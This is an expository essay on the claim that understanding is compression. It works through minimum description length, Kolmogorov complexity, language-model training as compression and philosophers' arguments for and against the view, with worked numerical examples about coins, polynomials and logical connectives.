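# Understanding as compression, in people and in language models

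## Codes, models and next-word prediction

Some philosophers, mathematicians and AI researchers hold that understanding something means having a short description of it from which one can reconstruct the details. Others agree that people who understand a subject can usually describe it briefly, but deny that having a short description is the same as understanding. The dispute now extends to large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, because they are trained to predict text, and a model that predicts a text well can be used to encode it in a shorter form.

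Suppose one person has a printed table that gives the time a dropped stone takes to reach the ground from every height up to a hundred metres. Another person has no table but knows that the time is proportional to the square root of the height, and knows the constant. Both can answer correctly for any height in the table. What does the second person have that the first lacks? Does a language model trained to predict the next word on an enormous amount of text have it too, or does it have something closer to a very large table?

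Philosophers similarly distinguish understanding a subject from knowing many separate facts about it. A person can know that it is raining while knowing very little else about rain, but understanding usually involves seeing how things connect (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Understanding*, 2021). The entry also cites Julia Annas's reading of Plato, in which a person with *episteme* (traditionally translated as "knowledge") has a systematic grasp of things and is not "a mere possessor of various truths".

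### Surprisal and code length

Suppose two people agree on a code, a list that pairs every possible message with its own string of 0s and 1s, before either knows which message they will need to send. There are only two strings of one bit, four of two bits and eight of three, so to keep messages short on average, the code should give the shortest strings to the most likely messages. The best code gives a message of probability p a string of −log₂ p bits, a number called the message's surprisal. A message with probability one half gets 1 bit, one with probability one quarter gets 2 bits, and one with probability one in a thousand gets about 10.

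Every probability distribution gives a code and every code gives a probability distribution, so looking for a short code means looking for good predictions. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald treats this link as the most important observation in the subject.

The description length of something is the number of bits it takes to write it down in an agreed code. The code must be agreed before the data are seen, because afterwards anyone can invent a code that represents exactly those data with the single digit 1. A code fixed beforehand can almost never compress random data by much. Grünwald shows that the probability of shortening a run of fair coin flips by more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

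Now take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and a run of 1,000 flips with 900 heads and 100 tails. Written raw, at one digit per flip, the run costs 1,000 bits. Someone who knows the bias can do better. Each head costs −log₂ 0.9, about 0.152 bits, and each tail costs −log₂ 0.1, about 3.32 bits. The heads come to 137 bits and the tails to 332, which makes 469. (No single flip can have a string 0.152 bits long, but a code for the whole run gets around this, and rounding adds at most one bit to the total.)

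Bad predictions require extra bits. Someone who believes the coin lands heads 80% of the time needs 522 bits for the same run, 53 more than necessary. Someone who has the bias backwards, and expects tails 90% of the time, needs about 3,005 bits, three times as many as someone who makes no prediction.

### Model cost and data cost

A receiver who does not know the bias cannot decode the 469-bit message, so the sender has to state the bias first. The number of bits this takes depends on how precisely the sender states it. For n flips, biases closer together than about 1/√n give nearly the same code length, so the sender only needs to distinguish roughly √n values, which takes ½ log₂ n bits. For 1,000 flips this is about 5 bits, give or take a small constant, which brings the whole description to about 474 bits.

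The 5 bits are L(M), the number of bits needed to state the model, rule or theory. The 469 bits are L(D|M), the number still needed to recover the data once the model is known. Under the principle of minimum description length (MDL), which the statistician Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, we choose the model with the smallest L(M) + L(D|M). *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), a later review that Grünwald co-wrote, states that the best explanation of the data is the one provided by the shortest description. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether such a description really explains the data.

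A model overfits when it includes detail that matches accidents in the data at hand but doesn't improve its fit to new data. For example, a fair coin might give 510 heads in 1,000 flips. A model that assigns a 51% probability to heads fits this run better than a fair-coin model does, but it shortens the encoded data by only about 0.3 bits and takes 5 bits to state, so MDL selects the fair-coin model.

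The extreme case is a model that consists of the whole record. Grünwald's version is a chain in which each outcome depends on all the earlier ones, with its settings chosen so that the observed sequence has probability 1. For the 90% coin the bits come out like this:

| Model | Model cost | Data cost | Total | Data cost of 1,000 new flips (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one digit per flip | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
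| "Heads 90% of the time" | 5 | 469 | 474 | 469 |
| The full list of flips | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | Infinite |

The last row is infinite because the list gives probability zero to any new flip that differs from the old one in the same place, and −log₂ 0 is infinite. The model can be softened to give each old flip an 82% chance of recurring in the same place, which is how often two runs of this coin agree. It then needs 680 bits for the new flips, compared with 469 for the bias alone. A cleverer code could store the list in 474 bits instead of 1,000, but only by stating the bias first, so the saving would still come from the rule.

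How complex a model the data can justify depends on how much data there is. If each flip depended slightly on the one before, describing that dependence would take about 5 more bits, and over 1,000 flips it might save fewer bits than that. But the saving grows in proportion to the number of flips, while the number of bits needed to describe the dependence grows only with the logarithm of that number. With enough flips, the more complex model therefore gives a shorter total description. Grünwald uses this to answer the complaint that simple models are no good in a complex world. On this account, MDL is a strategy for learning from limited data, and using it does not imply that the world is simple.

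A model's probabilities determine how many bits it takes to encode the data. The number of bits needed to describe the model itself is more arbitrary, because it depends on a code for models, and a model that is short in one person's code may be long in another's. Counting a model's adjustable numbers is not enough either. Fechner's law and Stevens' law, two formulas for how perceived brightness grows with the intensity of a light, have two adjustable numbers each. In an experiment that Grünwald reports, Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's formula and then fitted both formulas to them. Stevens' formula fitted better in 67% of the trials, although Fechner's had produced the data, because Stevens' can fit a wider range of curves. Later versions of MDL therefore add bits to a family of models according to the range of data it could have fitted.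 This removes much of the arbitrariness, at least where the candidates are a few well-behaved families.

### The shortest program

The coin example assumes a fixed set of models. If we instead allow any computer program as a description, we get the Kolmogorov complexity of a string, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string and then halts. The pattern 0001 repeated 2,500 times is 10,000 digits long, and one line of code prints it. The digits of π look random if we only count how often each digit appears, but a short program can generate as many of them as we like. For a sequence of 10,000 fair coin flips, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence itself.

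A string's complexity depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program in one general-purpose language can begin with a translator for another, and the translator's length doesn't depend on the string that follows. So the string's complexities in any two such languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits. That number hardly matters for long strings, but for short ones it can be larger than the differences between the hypotheses being compared, in which case the choice of language decides which hypothesis looks simplest.

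A worse obstacle to using the idea directly is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. If such a program existed and were a million bits long, we could add a few lines to make it go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. The new program would be little more than a million bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a billion bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the original program cannot exist. The length of a compressed file plus its decompressor gives an upper limit on the original string's complexity, but there is no general way to establish that a short description is the shortest. Practical MDL therefore uses narrower description methods, such as coins or polynomials, for which we can compute the lengths.

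### Keeping everything and keeping what matters

The codes above are lossless, meaning the receiver recovers every flip. The usual measure of success is the compression rate, which is the compressed size divided by the original size (lower is better). For the coin, it is 0.47. On average, no lossless code can use fewer bits than the entropy of the source, which is the average surprisal under the true probabilities. Here the entropy is 0.469 bits per flip.

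Compressing below the floor requires discarding information, which is called lossy compression. Whether a lossy code is good depends on its purpose. For example, keeping only the number of heads in the run takes about 10 bits and discards the order of the flips. This loses nothing useful for estimating the coin's bias, but nearly everything about how the 500th flip landed.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned this observation into a procedure. Let X be the full input, Y the target that one cares about, and T a summary of X. Write I(A;B) for the mutual information of A and B, which is the average number of bits that knowing one saves in describing the other. The information bottleneck chooses the summary that minimises

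I(T;X) − β · I(T;Y).

The first term counts the bits that the summary keeps about the input, and the second counts the bits that it provides about the target. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At β = 0, the best summary treats all inputs the same and carries no information about them. As β grows, the best summary becomes as detailed as one likes. The paper's leading example is speech. A transcript needs orders of magnitude fewer bits than the sound wave and keeps all the words. If the target is the speaker's identity, though, the transcript is a poor summary, and a record of the voice's pitch and timbre would serve better.

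The method therefore measures relevance only after somebody has supplied a target. This limits its use as a definition of understanding, since much of understanding seems to lie in knowing which features of a thing matter.

### How a language model learns

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives "un", "believ" and "able" as an example. Developers fix the list of tokens before training, commonly by byte-pair encoding, which began as a file-compression method. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, work through the string abcababc. The most common neighbouring pair is ab, and replacing it with a new symbol d gives dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. The same procedure, applied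 to large amounts of English, turns an alphabet of about a hundred characters into tens of thousands of tokens, and most of the common words become single tokens.

Inside the model, each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that places it at a point in a space of many dimensions. These numbers are among the model's weights, the very large set of adjustable numbers that are set by training and determine the model's predictions.

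The first stage, pre-training, starts from random weights and a vast body of text, most of it from the web. At each position the model gives probabilities for the next token, and the training program looks up the probability of the token that came next in the text. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 50%, the surprisal is 1 bit; at 90% it would be 0.15 bits. The average of these surprisals is the cross-entropy loss. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch of text.

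The loss has two parts, as the coin bettor's total did. Of the 522 bits for the person who believed in an 80% bias, 469 were unavoidable and 53 came from the wrong belief. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) explain in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that the loss on text equals the text's entropy plus the model's excess prediction error, and that training can reduce only the second part. They also show that arithmetic coding can use a model's predictions to encode an entire document losslessly in at most 2 bits more than its total surprisal. This is why minimising the training loss also minimises the model's compression rate when it is used as a compressor, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes.

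Short codes yield good predictions under narrower conditions than the reverse. Mazor and colleagues prove that a compressor yields an equally good predictor if it preserves order, meaning that the codewords sort in the same alphabetical order as the texts. Without that condition, if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, on which much of cryptography rests), then for some sources a fast compressor reaches the entropy exactly, while every fast next-token predictor falls short by an amount that grows with the length of the text. The probabilities that correspond to the code still exist mathematically, but nobody can compute them in reasonable time. An ideal code for some data therefore doesn't guarantee the ability to predict them, which counts against simply equating compression with prediction.

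The training loss counts only the bits needed to encode the text, not those needed to encode the model. But a receiver needs the model to decode the text, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) concedes that, strictly speaking, the bits for the weights should be counted as well.

After pre-training, developers train the model further, first on chosen examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-reward responses more likely. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model scores each response as a stand-in for people's preferences. Reinforcement learning aims to increase reward and no longer directly aims to shorten the code for web text.

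How far an argument about compression applies to finished models depends partly on how much the training after pre-training adds. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) cites 2025 evidence that this later training mainly raises the chance of a useful answer on the first try and does not fundamentally extend the model's reasoning. That evidence predates the strongest current models, so it only weakly supports ignoring the later training.

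### World models

Much of the argument over whether a language model has the rule or only the table depends on what "world model" means. A world model is an internal representation of the states and rules of a domain that a system uses to predict or act in it. It need not be complete. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a model of the atmosphere that includes only what matters for forecasting the weather.

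Zhu finds the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, and some definitions assume that compression suffices for a model of the world. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model as a compression of the way the physical world passes from state to state, built with limited computing power. That definition may be a good guide for engineers, but it can't help decide whether compression suffices.

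Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a test that a network could pass or fail. They examine the network's internal activity rather than its accuracy. Like the printed table, a program could look up every sequence of tic-tac-toe moves and return the correct board every time, yet they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. On their criteria, a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, can compute the state of the world from the network's internal activity. The network has learned that model only if no equally simple function could compute the same state directly from the input, since otherwise the model was already in the data. They deliberately leave out the effects of actions, so a network could pass by accurately representing the current board without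 representing how a move would change it.

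## The case that understanding is compression

On the view that understanding is compression, someone who knows the formula for falling stones understands falling bodies better than someone who owns the printed table, because she can calculate everything in the table from a short formula. On this view, understanding is just having the short description and being able to work out the details from it.

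### From Leibniz to Schmidhuber

The idea is much older than computers. In his *Discourse on Metaphysics* of 1686, Leibniz imagines someone jotting down points at random on paper. He maintains that however the points fall, some geometric line follows a fixed rule and passes through all of them in the order they were drawn. Because even random points fit some rule, a world counts as orderly only if its rule is simple, since whatever follows an extremely complex rule "passes for irregular". Leibniz thought God had chosen the world that is simplest in hypotheses and richest in phenomena, and he likened a perfect agent to a learned author who fits the most truths into the smallest volume.

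Two centuries after Leibniz wrote about how God makes a world, the physicist Ernst Mach applied a similar standard to how people describe one. His 1882 address *The Economical Nature of Physical Inquiry* uses almost the same example as the table of falling stones. Galileo's law, he says, is a complete substitute for a table of falls, because anyone who knows the law can quickly construct the table. Nobody could remember every case of light bending as it passes from one material into another, but we can work out any of them from the law of refraction and one number for each pair of materials. Mach thought a natural law was only a condensed report of the facts, one that leaves out whatever is unimportant to us. In modern terms, he was describing lossy compression.

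Mach's economy is about saving mental effort, though, which isn't quite the same as shortening a description and sometimes requires storing more. He also praises multiplication tables and tables of logarithms because they spare us from repeating old calculations. A table of logarithms takes up far more room than the rule for computing it.

In *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity, complexity* (2002), the mathematician Gregory Chaitin treats a scientific theory as a computer program that outputs the observations, measures it only by its length, and defends the thesis that "comprehension is compression". He found Leibniz's problem in the work of Hermann Weyl, who wrote in 1932 that the notion of a law becomes empty if laws can be as complicated as we like. Any finite set of facts has a program of the same length that simply prints them. In *Epistemology as Information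 Theory* (2005), Chaitin says that such a program doesn't count as a theory, and that a theory succeeds only to the extent that it has fewer bits than the facts. To the objection that people understood things before there were computers, he replies that they did but couldn't measure how well.

Chaitin acknowledges that this measure assumes the choice of programming language doesn't matter much, which he calls debatable, and that it ignores how long the program takes to run. Ignoring running time is a problem when applying the measure to people. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a short program could in principle use them to find the best move in any position by trying every continuation. Perfect play therefore has a very short description, but someone who learned the rules this morning doesn't understand chess well. Human understanding also depends on what a person can work out from the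 description in a reasonable time.

These accounts describe a finished theory, but the computer scientist Schmidhuber is more interested in the moment when somebody finds one. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) sets out a design for a curious machine. The machine stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode the record. It receives a reward in proportion to the bits it saves, and it chooses actions that it predicts will bring more reward. Suppose it watches the coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Discovering the bias shortens the record of 1,000 flips from 1,000 bits to about 474, which earns a reward of about 526. The remaining bits are noise, so the machine can't earn any more reward from the coin.

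A machine of this kind would soon get bored in a dark room, where it can already predict everything, or in front of a screen of white noise, which it can never learn to predict. Schmidhuber concludes that Shannon's measure of information, which is highest for white noise, doesn't capture what people mean by surprise. He reserves the word "discovery" for unusually large gains in compression, such as those from Newton's law of gravity, and notes that Einstein's general relativity brought further gains by accounting for deviations from Newton's predictions. His theory fits some familiar facts about curiosity, including that the same lecture can bore an expert and a beginner for opposite reasons. But he claims only a qualitative fit, and the design assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help in predicting the future.

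### Explaining more with fewer assumptions

Philosophers of science reached a similar position by asking how explanations give us understanding. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, rejects the view that they do so by showing that an event was to be expected. A falling barometer gives us good reason to expect a storm, but it doesn't explain the storm. He also rejects the idea that explaining means relating the unfamiliar to the familiar. Physicists explain the bending of light, which is familiar, by electromagnetic waves, which are much less so. Most people are familiar with refrigerators but don't understand how they work.

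Friedman proposes that an explanation gives us understanding by reducing the number of laws we have to accept independently of one another. Before Newton, for example, people had to accept Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion separately. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation imply both, to a good approximation. We may have no explanation for Newton's laws themselves, but we now have fewer laws to accept without explanation.

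The barometer is awkward for the compression view too, since knowing the reading shortens the code for tomorrow's weather. A defender can borrow Friedman's answer and say that the reading saves some bits about storms in one place, while a theory of the atmosphere saves bits about storms, winds and barometers everywhere. The reading then differs from the theory only in how much it compresses, which may not satisfy someone who thinks the reading gives no understanding at all.

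Counting laws is harder than it sounds. If we join Kepler's laws and a law about gases with the word "and", we get a single statement that entails both but explains neither. Friedman avoids this by counting only what we could have separate grounds for accepting, though critics have objected to how he uses that idea. Counting bits requires no special rule, because two unrelated laws take about as many bits to write in one sentence as in two.

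Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, also defends explanation as unification, but he counts patterns of argument. In one of his patterns, from evolutionary biology, descendant groups have a trait because an ancestral group had it, the trait is heritable, and nothing intervened to change it. By filling in different groups and traits, a biologist can use this one pattern to explain many facts. Kitcher prefers the set of patterns that yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, provided that the patterns are stringent, meaning that they restrict what can go in the blanks. Without this condition, "the gods wanted it, and whatever the gods want happens" would explain everything. Counting bits again rules out this pattern without a separate condition. The pattern is short, but we would have to write out every fact in full to fill in the blank, so it saves no bits.

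Unification and description length differ in two ways. Friedman counts a long law and a short law as one law each, whereas a longer law adds more bits to the description length. On both unification accounts, a fact either follows from the theory or it doesn't. Under MDL, a law that is only approximately right can still shorten the description, because listing its small errors takes fewer bits than listing the raw data.

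A mathematical example from Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* (1989) shows a less obvious difference. A group is a set with an operation that behaves somewhat like multiplication. The usual axioms require an element that works like the number 1 and an inverse for every element. For finite groups, we could instead require that division has at most one answer. In the finite case, each set of axioms entails the other and is about as long to state, so a count of bits gives us little reason to choose between them. Yet mathematicians regard the usual axioms as more fundamental. Kitcher's explanation is that the usual axioms also entail unique division in the infinite case, while the reverse argument fails there. For example, take the positive whole numbers under addition, where subtraction plays the role of division. Subtraction never has two answers, but the set has no zero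 to act as the number 1 does in multiplication, and no negative numbers to act as inverses. A count of bits can therefore account for the mathematicians' preference only if it includes cases beyond finite groups.

Kitcher also gives an example that strongly favours the compression view. Suppose that over a century the hospitals of a city record 1.04 boys born for every girl. The complete causal history of this ratio would include the circumstances of every conception and pregnancy, which nobody asking for an explanation wants. Natural selection favours roughly equal numbers of males and females at reproductive age, and more males die before then, so more have to be born. This account leaves out nearly everything that happened, yet we understand the ratio better from it than from the full record.

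### Wilkenfeld's definition

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, turns these ideas into a definition meant to cover the understanding of people and paintings as well as scientific laws. On this definition, one person understands something better than another in a given context to the extent that the first has a representation, and a process for using it, that can generate more useful information about the thing from a shorter accurate description.

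His main example is logic. Students who have just crammed for an exam may be able to recite more facts about first-order logic than he can, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that he has never memorised. He remembers some basic facts, rules and rules of thumb, and rebuilds the derivation when he needs it. A student he knew in graduate school memorised an entire soundness proof for an unusual system whose only connective was the Sheffer stroke. A soundness proof shows that a system's rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. If the student had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. A logician remembers that the proof works by induction on the length of a derivation (if each rule preserves truth, so does any chain of them) and can fill in the rest.

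Here the representation is what the logician remembers about the system and the plan of the proof, and the process is her skill at carrying out such proofs. She needs both. A fair count of length has to include the process, just as a fair count of a compressed file's size has to include the decompressor. Otherwise the crammed student could call his memorised proof a process and claim to need no representation at all.

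Once we include the process, cramming may well store a single derivation in fewer bits, since the rules of the system and the skill of using them could easily take more bits than 25 lines of symbols. The logician compresses more overall because the same rules and skill yield any number of other derivations. So the example supports Wilkenfeld only if the thing to understand is first-order logic, as he intends, rather than one derivation on one exam.

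The information also has to be useful. Knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses, for example, wouldn't help a student in a logic exam. For Wilkenfeld, the context determines which kind of information counts, such as information about causes or proofs. Someone who can generate more of that kind understands better, even if nobody needs the extra information at the time. They must also have some idea of which information is relevant. Without this requirement, a person who could produce endless true statements about logic, but couldn't tell which ones answered a question, might count as understanding it better than someone with a better sense of the subject.

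For Wilkenfeld, whether someone understands a subject outright depends on how they compare with others and on what the context demands. A student may understand logic well enough to pass a course but not well enough to run a logic programme.

He is less committed to requiring accuracy. He includes the requirement because he has argued elsewhere that accuracy improves understanding, but says readers who think false theories can provide understanding may drop it. Some limit on falsehood must remain, however, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Without a limit, a person who believed one short contradiction could generate all the information there is.

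The last part of the definition is description length. Wilkenfeld measures it with two-part MDL, which adds the length of the model to the length of the data encoded using that model. Supporters of MDL usually present it as a method of learning, but Wilkenfeld makes the stronger claim that it captures what it means to learn something well. His definition clearly ranks two people when they can generate the same information but one needs a shorter description, or when their descriptions are equally long but one can generate more. It is less clear how to rank an expert who can generate much more but needs a much longer description. Wilkenfeld sometimes speaks of the ratio of output to stored material, but a ratio alone could rank someone who knows a single neat trick above the expert.

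### Supply and demand

Wilkenfeld's historical example is Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He says that most of its important results fit into a high-school textbook, and that someone who remembers a few principles of supply and demand can use them to work out a good deal about an economy. For example, they can tell without a detailed model of the oil industry that a hurricane on the Gulf Coast will raise the price of oil, because production there falls while buyers want about as much oil as before.

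Wilkenfeld prefers this example to Newton's laws because many of Smith's ideas were already in circulation. It suggests that understanding can improve without new data, when somebody finds a better description of what people already know. It also shows why it matters how well a person can unpack a description. Smith saw that his principles would lead to a problem with monopolies. Wilkenfeld thinks many politicians who repeat the principles overlook this, so they have the same short description as Smith but are worse at unpacking it.

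The example is only an illustration, since nobody has counted the bits. The principles also let us predict which way the price of oil will move but not how far, so how much they compress depends on how much detail we ask for. Wilkenfeld hopes that compression will eventually let people compare claims of understanding numerically, but he calls this advantage speculative.

A commentator suggested to Wilkenfeld that usefulness alone explains these examples, and that we could define understanding as useful knowledge without mentioning compression. Wilkenfeld answers that understanding lets a person go beyond what they already have, and that being able to derive one new consequence of a theory is worth much less than being able to construct whole new proofs. Once we compare what a person can generate with what they have stored, he says, we have accepted that compression matters. This is a good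 argument that generating new information matters, but it gives less support to the claim that, if two people can generate exactly the same things equally well, the one who has stored less understands more.

Morales Carbonell's later paper, *Compressing Graphs*, proposes that what we grasp when we understand something has the form of a network, which we can then compress. The paper discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Georgi Gardiner about two robots with the same information on a topic. One stores it as a list of statements, and the other adds explicit links between them. Gardiner argues that the second robot is in the better position. Judged only by the number of bits stored, though, the second robot does worse unless the links allow it to drop some statements and work them out from the others.

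### Objections and replies

Some compression saves space without giving any insight. A student memorising a proof, for instance, could remember a quick rule for a long run of similar symbols and learn the rest by brute force. Wilkenfeld agrees that this wouldn't improve the student's understanding, but replies that his account is about people, and that the kinds of compression people find useful do generally bring understanding. Storing colour patterns is usually a poor way to understand a painting, for example, but knowing that the next patch is probably blue can be important for understanding Picasso's *The Old Guitarist*.

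If only the codes that suit human minds count, as this reply says, then understanding comes from compression plus something about human minds, and Wilkenfeld doesn't say what that something is. The reply also makes his definition hard to apply to a language model. He allows that storing patterns of symbols is a fine way for a computer to encode a proof, so a computer could compress very well and still not meet his standard.

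Another objection is that some understanding seems to involve nothing to unpack. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands why he is late when he tells her that a meeting ran long. He replies that his wife, who has sat through such meetings, understands his lateness better because she can work out what might have delayed the meeting and how he probably felt. His definition requires only that comparison, but the comparison doesn't explain why the girl's state counts as understanding at all.

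A better reply may be that the child does have something to unpack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, where someone explains being late with the word "traffic". On one view in the entry, the word passes on understanding as long as the listener already has the right concepts. Likewise, the father's sentence is short because the child already has most of what she needs to use it. If she knows what meetings are, and that people can't usually leave in the middle of one, she can infer that he set off late and that nothing is wrong with the car.

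People with excellent memories can still compress what they know, even though they don't need to. Wilkenfeld points out that he has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 times 12 and also knows how to get any product by repeated addition. It would be absurd if learning the table by heart made someone understand multiplication less, and nothing in his account stops a person from storing the same information twice. This seems right, provided that we read the definition as referring to the shortest adequate description a person has. If it covered everything in the person's head, memorising the table would count as a loss of understanding.

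Users of calculators raise the opposite worry, since they can't produce the results on their own. Wilkenfeld replies that scientists who depend on computers usually know what kind of result to expect, understand the theory well enough to set up the calculation, and can reason from the result. If an astronomer's computer freezes, we don't conclude that she has stopped understanding supernovae. Someone who knew only which button to press would understand very little, however impressive the output. On this account, understanding depends on the work people can do themselves, so knowing whom to ask doesn't amount to understanding.

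The hardest of these objections comes from physics. Statistical mechanics helps us understand heat, but it explains something that looks fairly simple by the motions of enormous numbers of molecules, which doesn't seem to simplify it. Wilkenfeld answers with a dilemma about the smallest mental state that is enough for understanding heat. If that state is too complicated to fit in a person's mind, it can't be what we attribute to people when we say they understand heat. If it does fit, it is simpler than the heat itself. In most contexts, a person needs the general principles by which moving molecules produce heat, but doesn't need to be able to recite the theorems.

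The dilemma doesn't establish as much as Wilkenfeld needs, because any thought about a gas, even a confused one, is simpler than the gas. He has to explain why a person who learns statistical mechanics understands heat better than a person who knows only the simpler laws of thermodynamics, and the two-part count is more helpful for this than the dilemma. Statistical mechanics takes longer to describe, but it also accounts for facts about gases that we would have to measure if we had only thermodynamics, such as how fast they diffuse and how much heat they absorb. The extra theory doesn't help someone who wants to know only that heat flows from hot things to cold ones, but it can reduce the total description length for someone who wants to know about the behaviour of gases in general, as we would expect from Friedman's account.

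### The tenth-degree polynomial

Wilkenfeld's main reason for valuing compression, apart from saving memory, is that it helps people avoid overfitting. He shows 22 data points scattered around a quadratic curve. A straight line misses the bend, and a tenth-degree polynomial fits the noise. He says we do best to remember the quadratic and that the points deviate from it somewhat.

Someone who wants to reproduce these particular points from the quadratic also has to remember 22 exact errors. Wilkenfeld concedes in a footnote that he thinks the tenth-degree polynomial would be better to store for this purpose. He accepts that if we want to understand only these data, the polynomial gives more understanding, even though the quadratic is the "real" function.

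He probably concedes too much. A tenth-degree polynomial has 11 adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass exactly through 22 points, and the description must also list its errors. A polynomial that does pass through all of them needs up to 22 numbers, stated about as precisely as the data, so it only restates the table.

By the rule used for the coin, each adjustable number takes about ½ log₂ 22 bits, or 2.2, to describe. The tenth-degree polynomial has eight more of these numbers than the quadratic, which adds about 18 bits. If the points really come from a quadratic with normally distributed noise, the polynomial's closer fit saves only about 9 bits on average. The quadratic therefore usually gives the shorter description, even of these 22 points alone. The polynomial gives the shorter one in about one such data set in twenty, although the rule is only approximate for so few points.

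The difficulty remains in those unlucky cases. A similar difficulty arises in the other direction. If the bend is slight and the points are few, a straight line may give a shorter total than the true quadratic. In both cases, the shortest description of the data at hand is not the one that would work best on new data.

Wilkenfeld answers that the quadratic is still the better choice for anyone who wants to know how these points fit in with everything else, because it predicts new data more accurately. This is reasonable, since hardly anyone wants to understand 22 points for their own sake. The advantage of the logician's rules and the usual axioms for groups also came from cases beyond the first ones. But this answer changes the view, so that understanding a subject now means having a short description that works for all of it, including the cases nobody has observed yet. The bits saved on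 the observed cases are then evidence of that understanding, but in one data set out of twenty they would point to the wrong curve.

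## The case that compression is only a sign of understanding

Other philosophers think that understanding is more than having a short description, although understanding usually makes one possible. In their view, a person who understands falling bodies can do without the table because she has grasped how the time of a fall depends on its height, and someone else could shorten the table without grasping this.

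### Zip files and shorthand

A zip program shortens a file by finding repeated strings and giving common symbols short codes. In the table of falling stones, the times for falls of 79 to 100 metres all begin with a 4. The program could save bits on each of those 22 entries, but nobody would say it had understood anything about falling.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives an example from astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets over two decades, and Kepler found three laws that fit the records. An ingenious stenographer could also have made Brahe's catalogue much shorter by abbreviating recurring terms, without learning anything about the planets.

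Whether Kepler's laws save more bits than the shorthand depends on how Brahe wrote his catalogue, so a defender of the compression view can't assume that they do. If he had spelled out every number in words, the shorthand could easily save more. The shortest version of the catalogue would use both the laws and the shorthand, and its length alone wouldn't tell us how much of the saving came from astronomy.

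Queloz and Beckmann accept that a zip program detects real patterns in a file. The experiments in *Language Modeling Is Compression* even used a standard file compressor to generate new data, though the results were noisy. Someone who had noticed only the repeated 4s could likewise guess that the time for 101 metres begins with a 4, but would have little idea of the next digit. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression always reflects sensitivity to some structure, and that we should ask which structure. The stenographer's method would work on other books in the same notation, but it wouldn't help anyone predict where Venus will be next month.

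Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, also treats compression as necessary for understanding but not sufficient. One of his reasons is shortcut learning, in which a system relies on a superficial feature that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data. For example, if nearly all the cats in a collection of photographs are indoors, a program can label most of the pictures correctly by checking the background. Freeborn says that such a system compresses noise rather than signal. Unlike the noise that a tenth-degree polynomial fits, however, the link between cats and indoor backgrounds would hold equally well in new photographs from the same source, so the program would pass a test on those and fail only on photographs from somewhere else.

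### One connective instead of five

In 1993, the philosopher Paul Humphreys published a different kind of example, in which a theory with fewer basic concepts makes its subject harder to follow. Logic textbooks usually have five connectives: "not", "and", "or", "if … then" and "if and only if". In 1913, Henry Sheffer showed that a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, can define all five. A↑B means that A and B are not both true. The proof that Wilkenfeld's fellow student memorised uses this connective.

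To say "not A" with the stroke, we write A↑A. "A or B" means that A and B are not both false, so we write "not A" and "not B" and join them with another stroke:

(A↑A)↑(B↑B).

A connective that joins two statements has a truth table with four yes-or-no entries, so it takes 4 bits to define. "Not" has two entries and takes 2 bits. The five usual connectives therefore take 18 bits in total, while the stroke takes only 4, so replacing them with the stroke shortens the model by 14 bits.

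We can compare how many bits the data needs by writing formulas about only two statements, A and B, with each connective in front of what it joins so that we don't need brackets. The usual system then has seven symbols, at about 2.8 bits each, and "A or B" takes three of them, or 8.4 bits. The stroke system has only three symbols, at about 1.6 bits each, but "A or B" takes seven of them, or 11.1 bits. Each "or" therefore takes 2.7 bits more in the stroke system, and by the sixth one we have used up all the bits we saved on definitions. The increase is larger for "A if and only if B", which takes 23 symbols in the form that Queloz and Beckmann give and still takes 11 in a shorter form. We could introduce an abbreviation for the pattern that means "or", but that would put "or" back into the system.

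Humphreys's example is therefore a problem for anyone who counts only axioms or basic concepts. Queloz and Beckmann point out that it is much less of a problem for someone who adds the length of the model to the length of the data encoded with it. Wilkenfeld replies instead that most people can only memorise the stroke system by brute force, so it doesn't compress anything for them. He also considers whether the stroke is hard merely because it is unfamiliar. To set this aside, he compares Frege's system, which used only "not" and "if … then", with the later method of natural deduction, which has more rules but stays closer to the way people reason. Both use familiar terms, and natural deduction still seems to him an advance in understanding.

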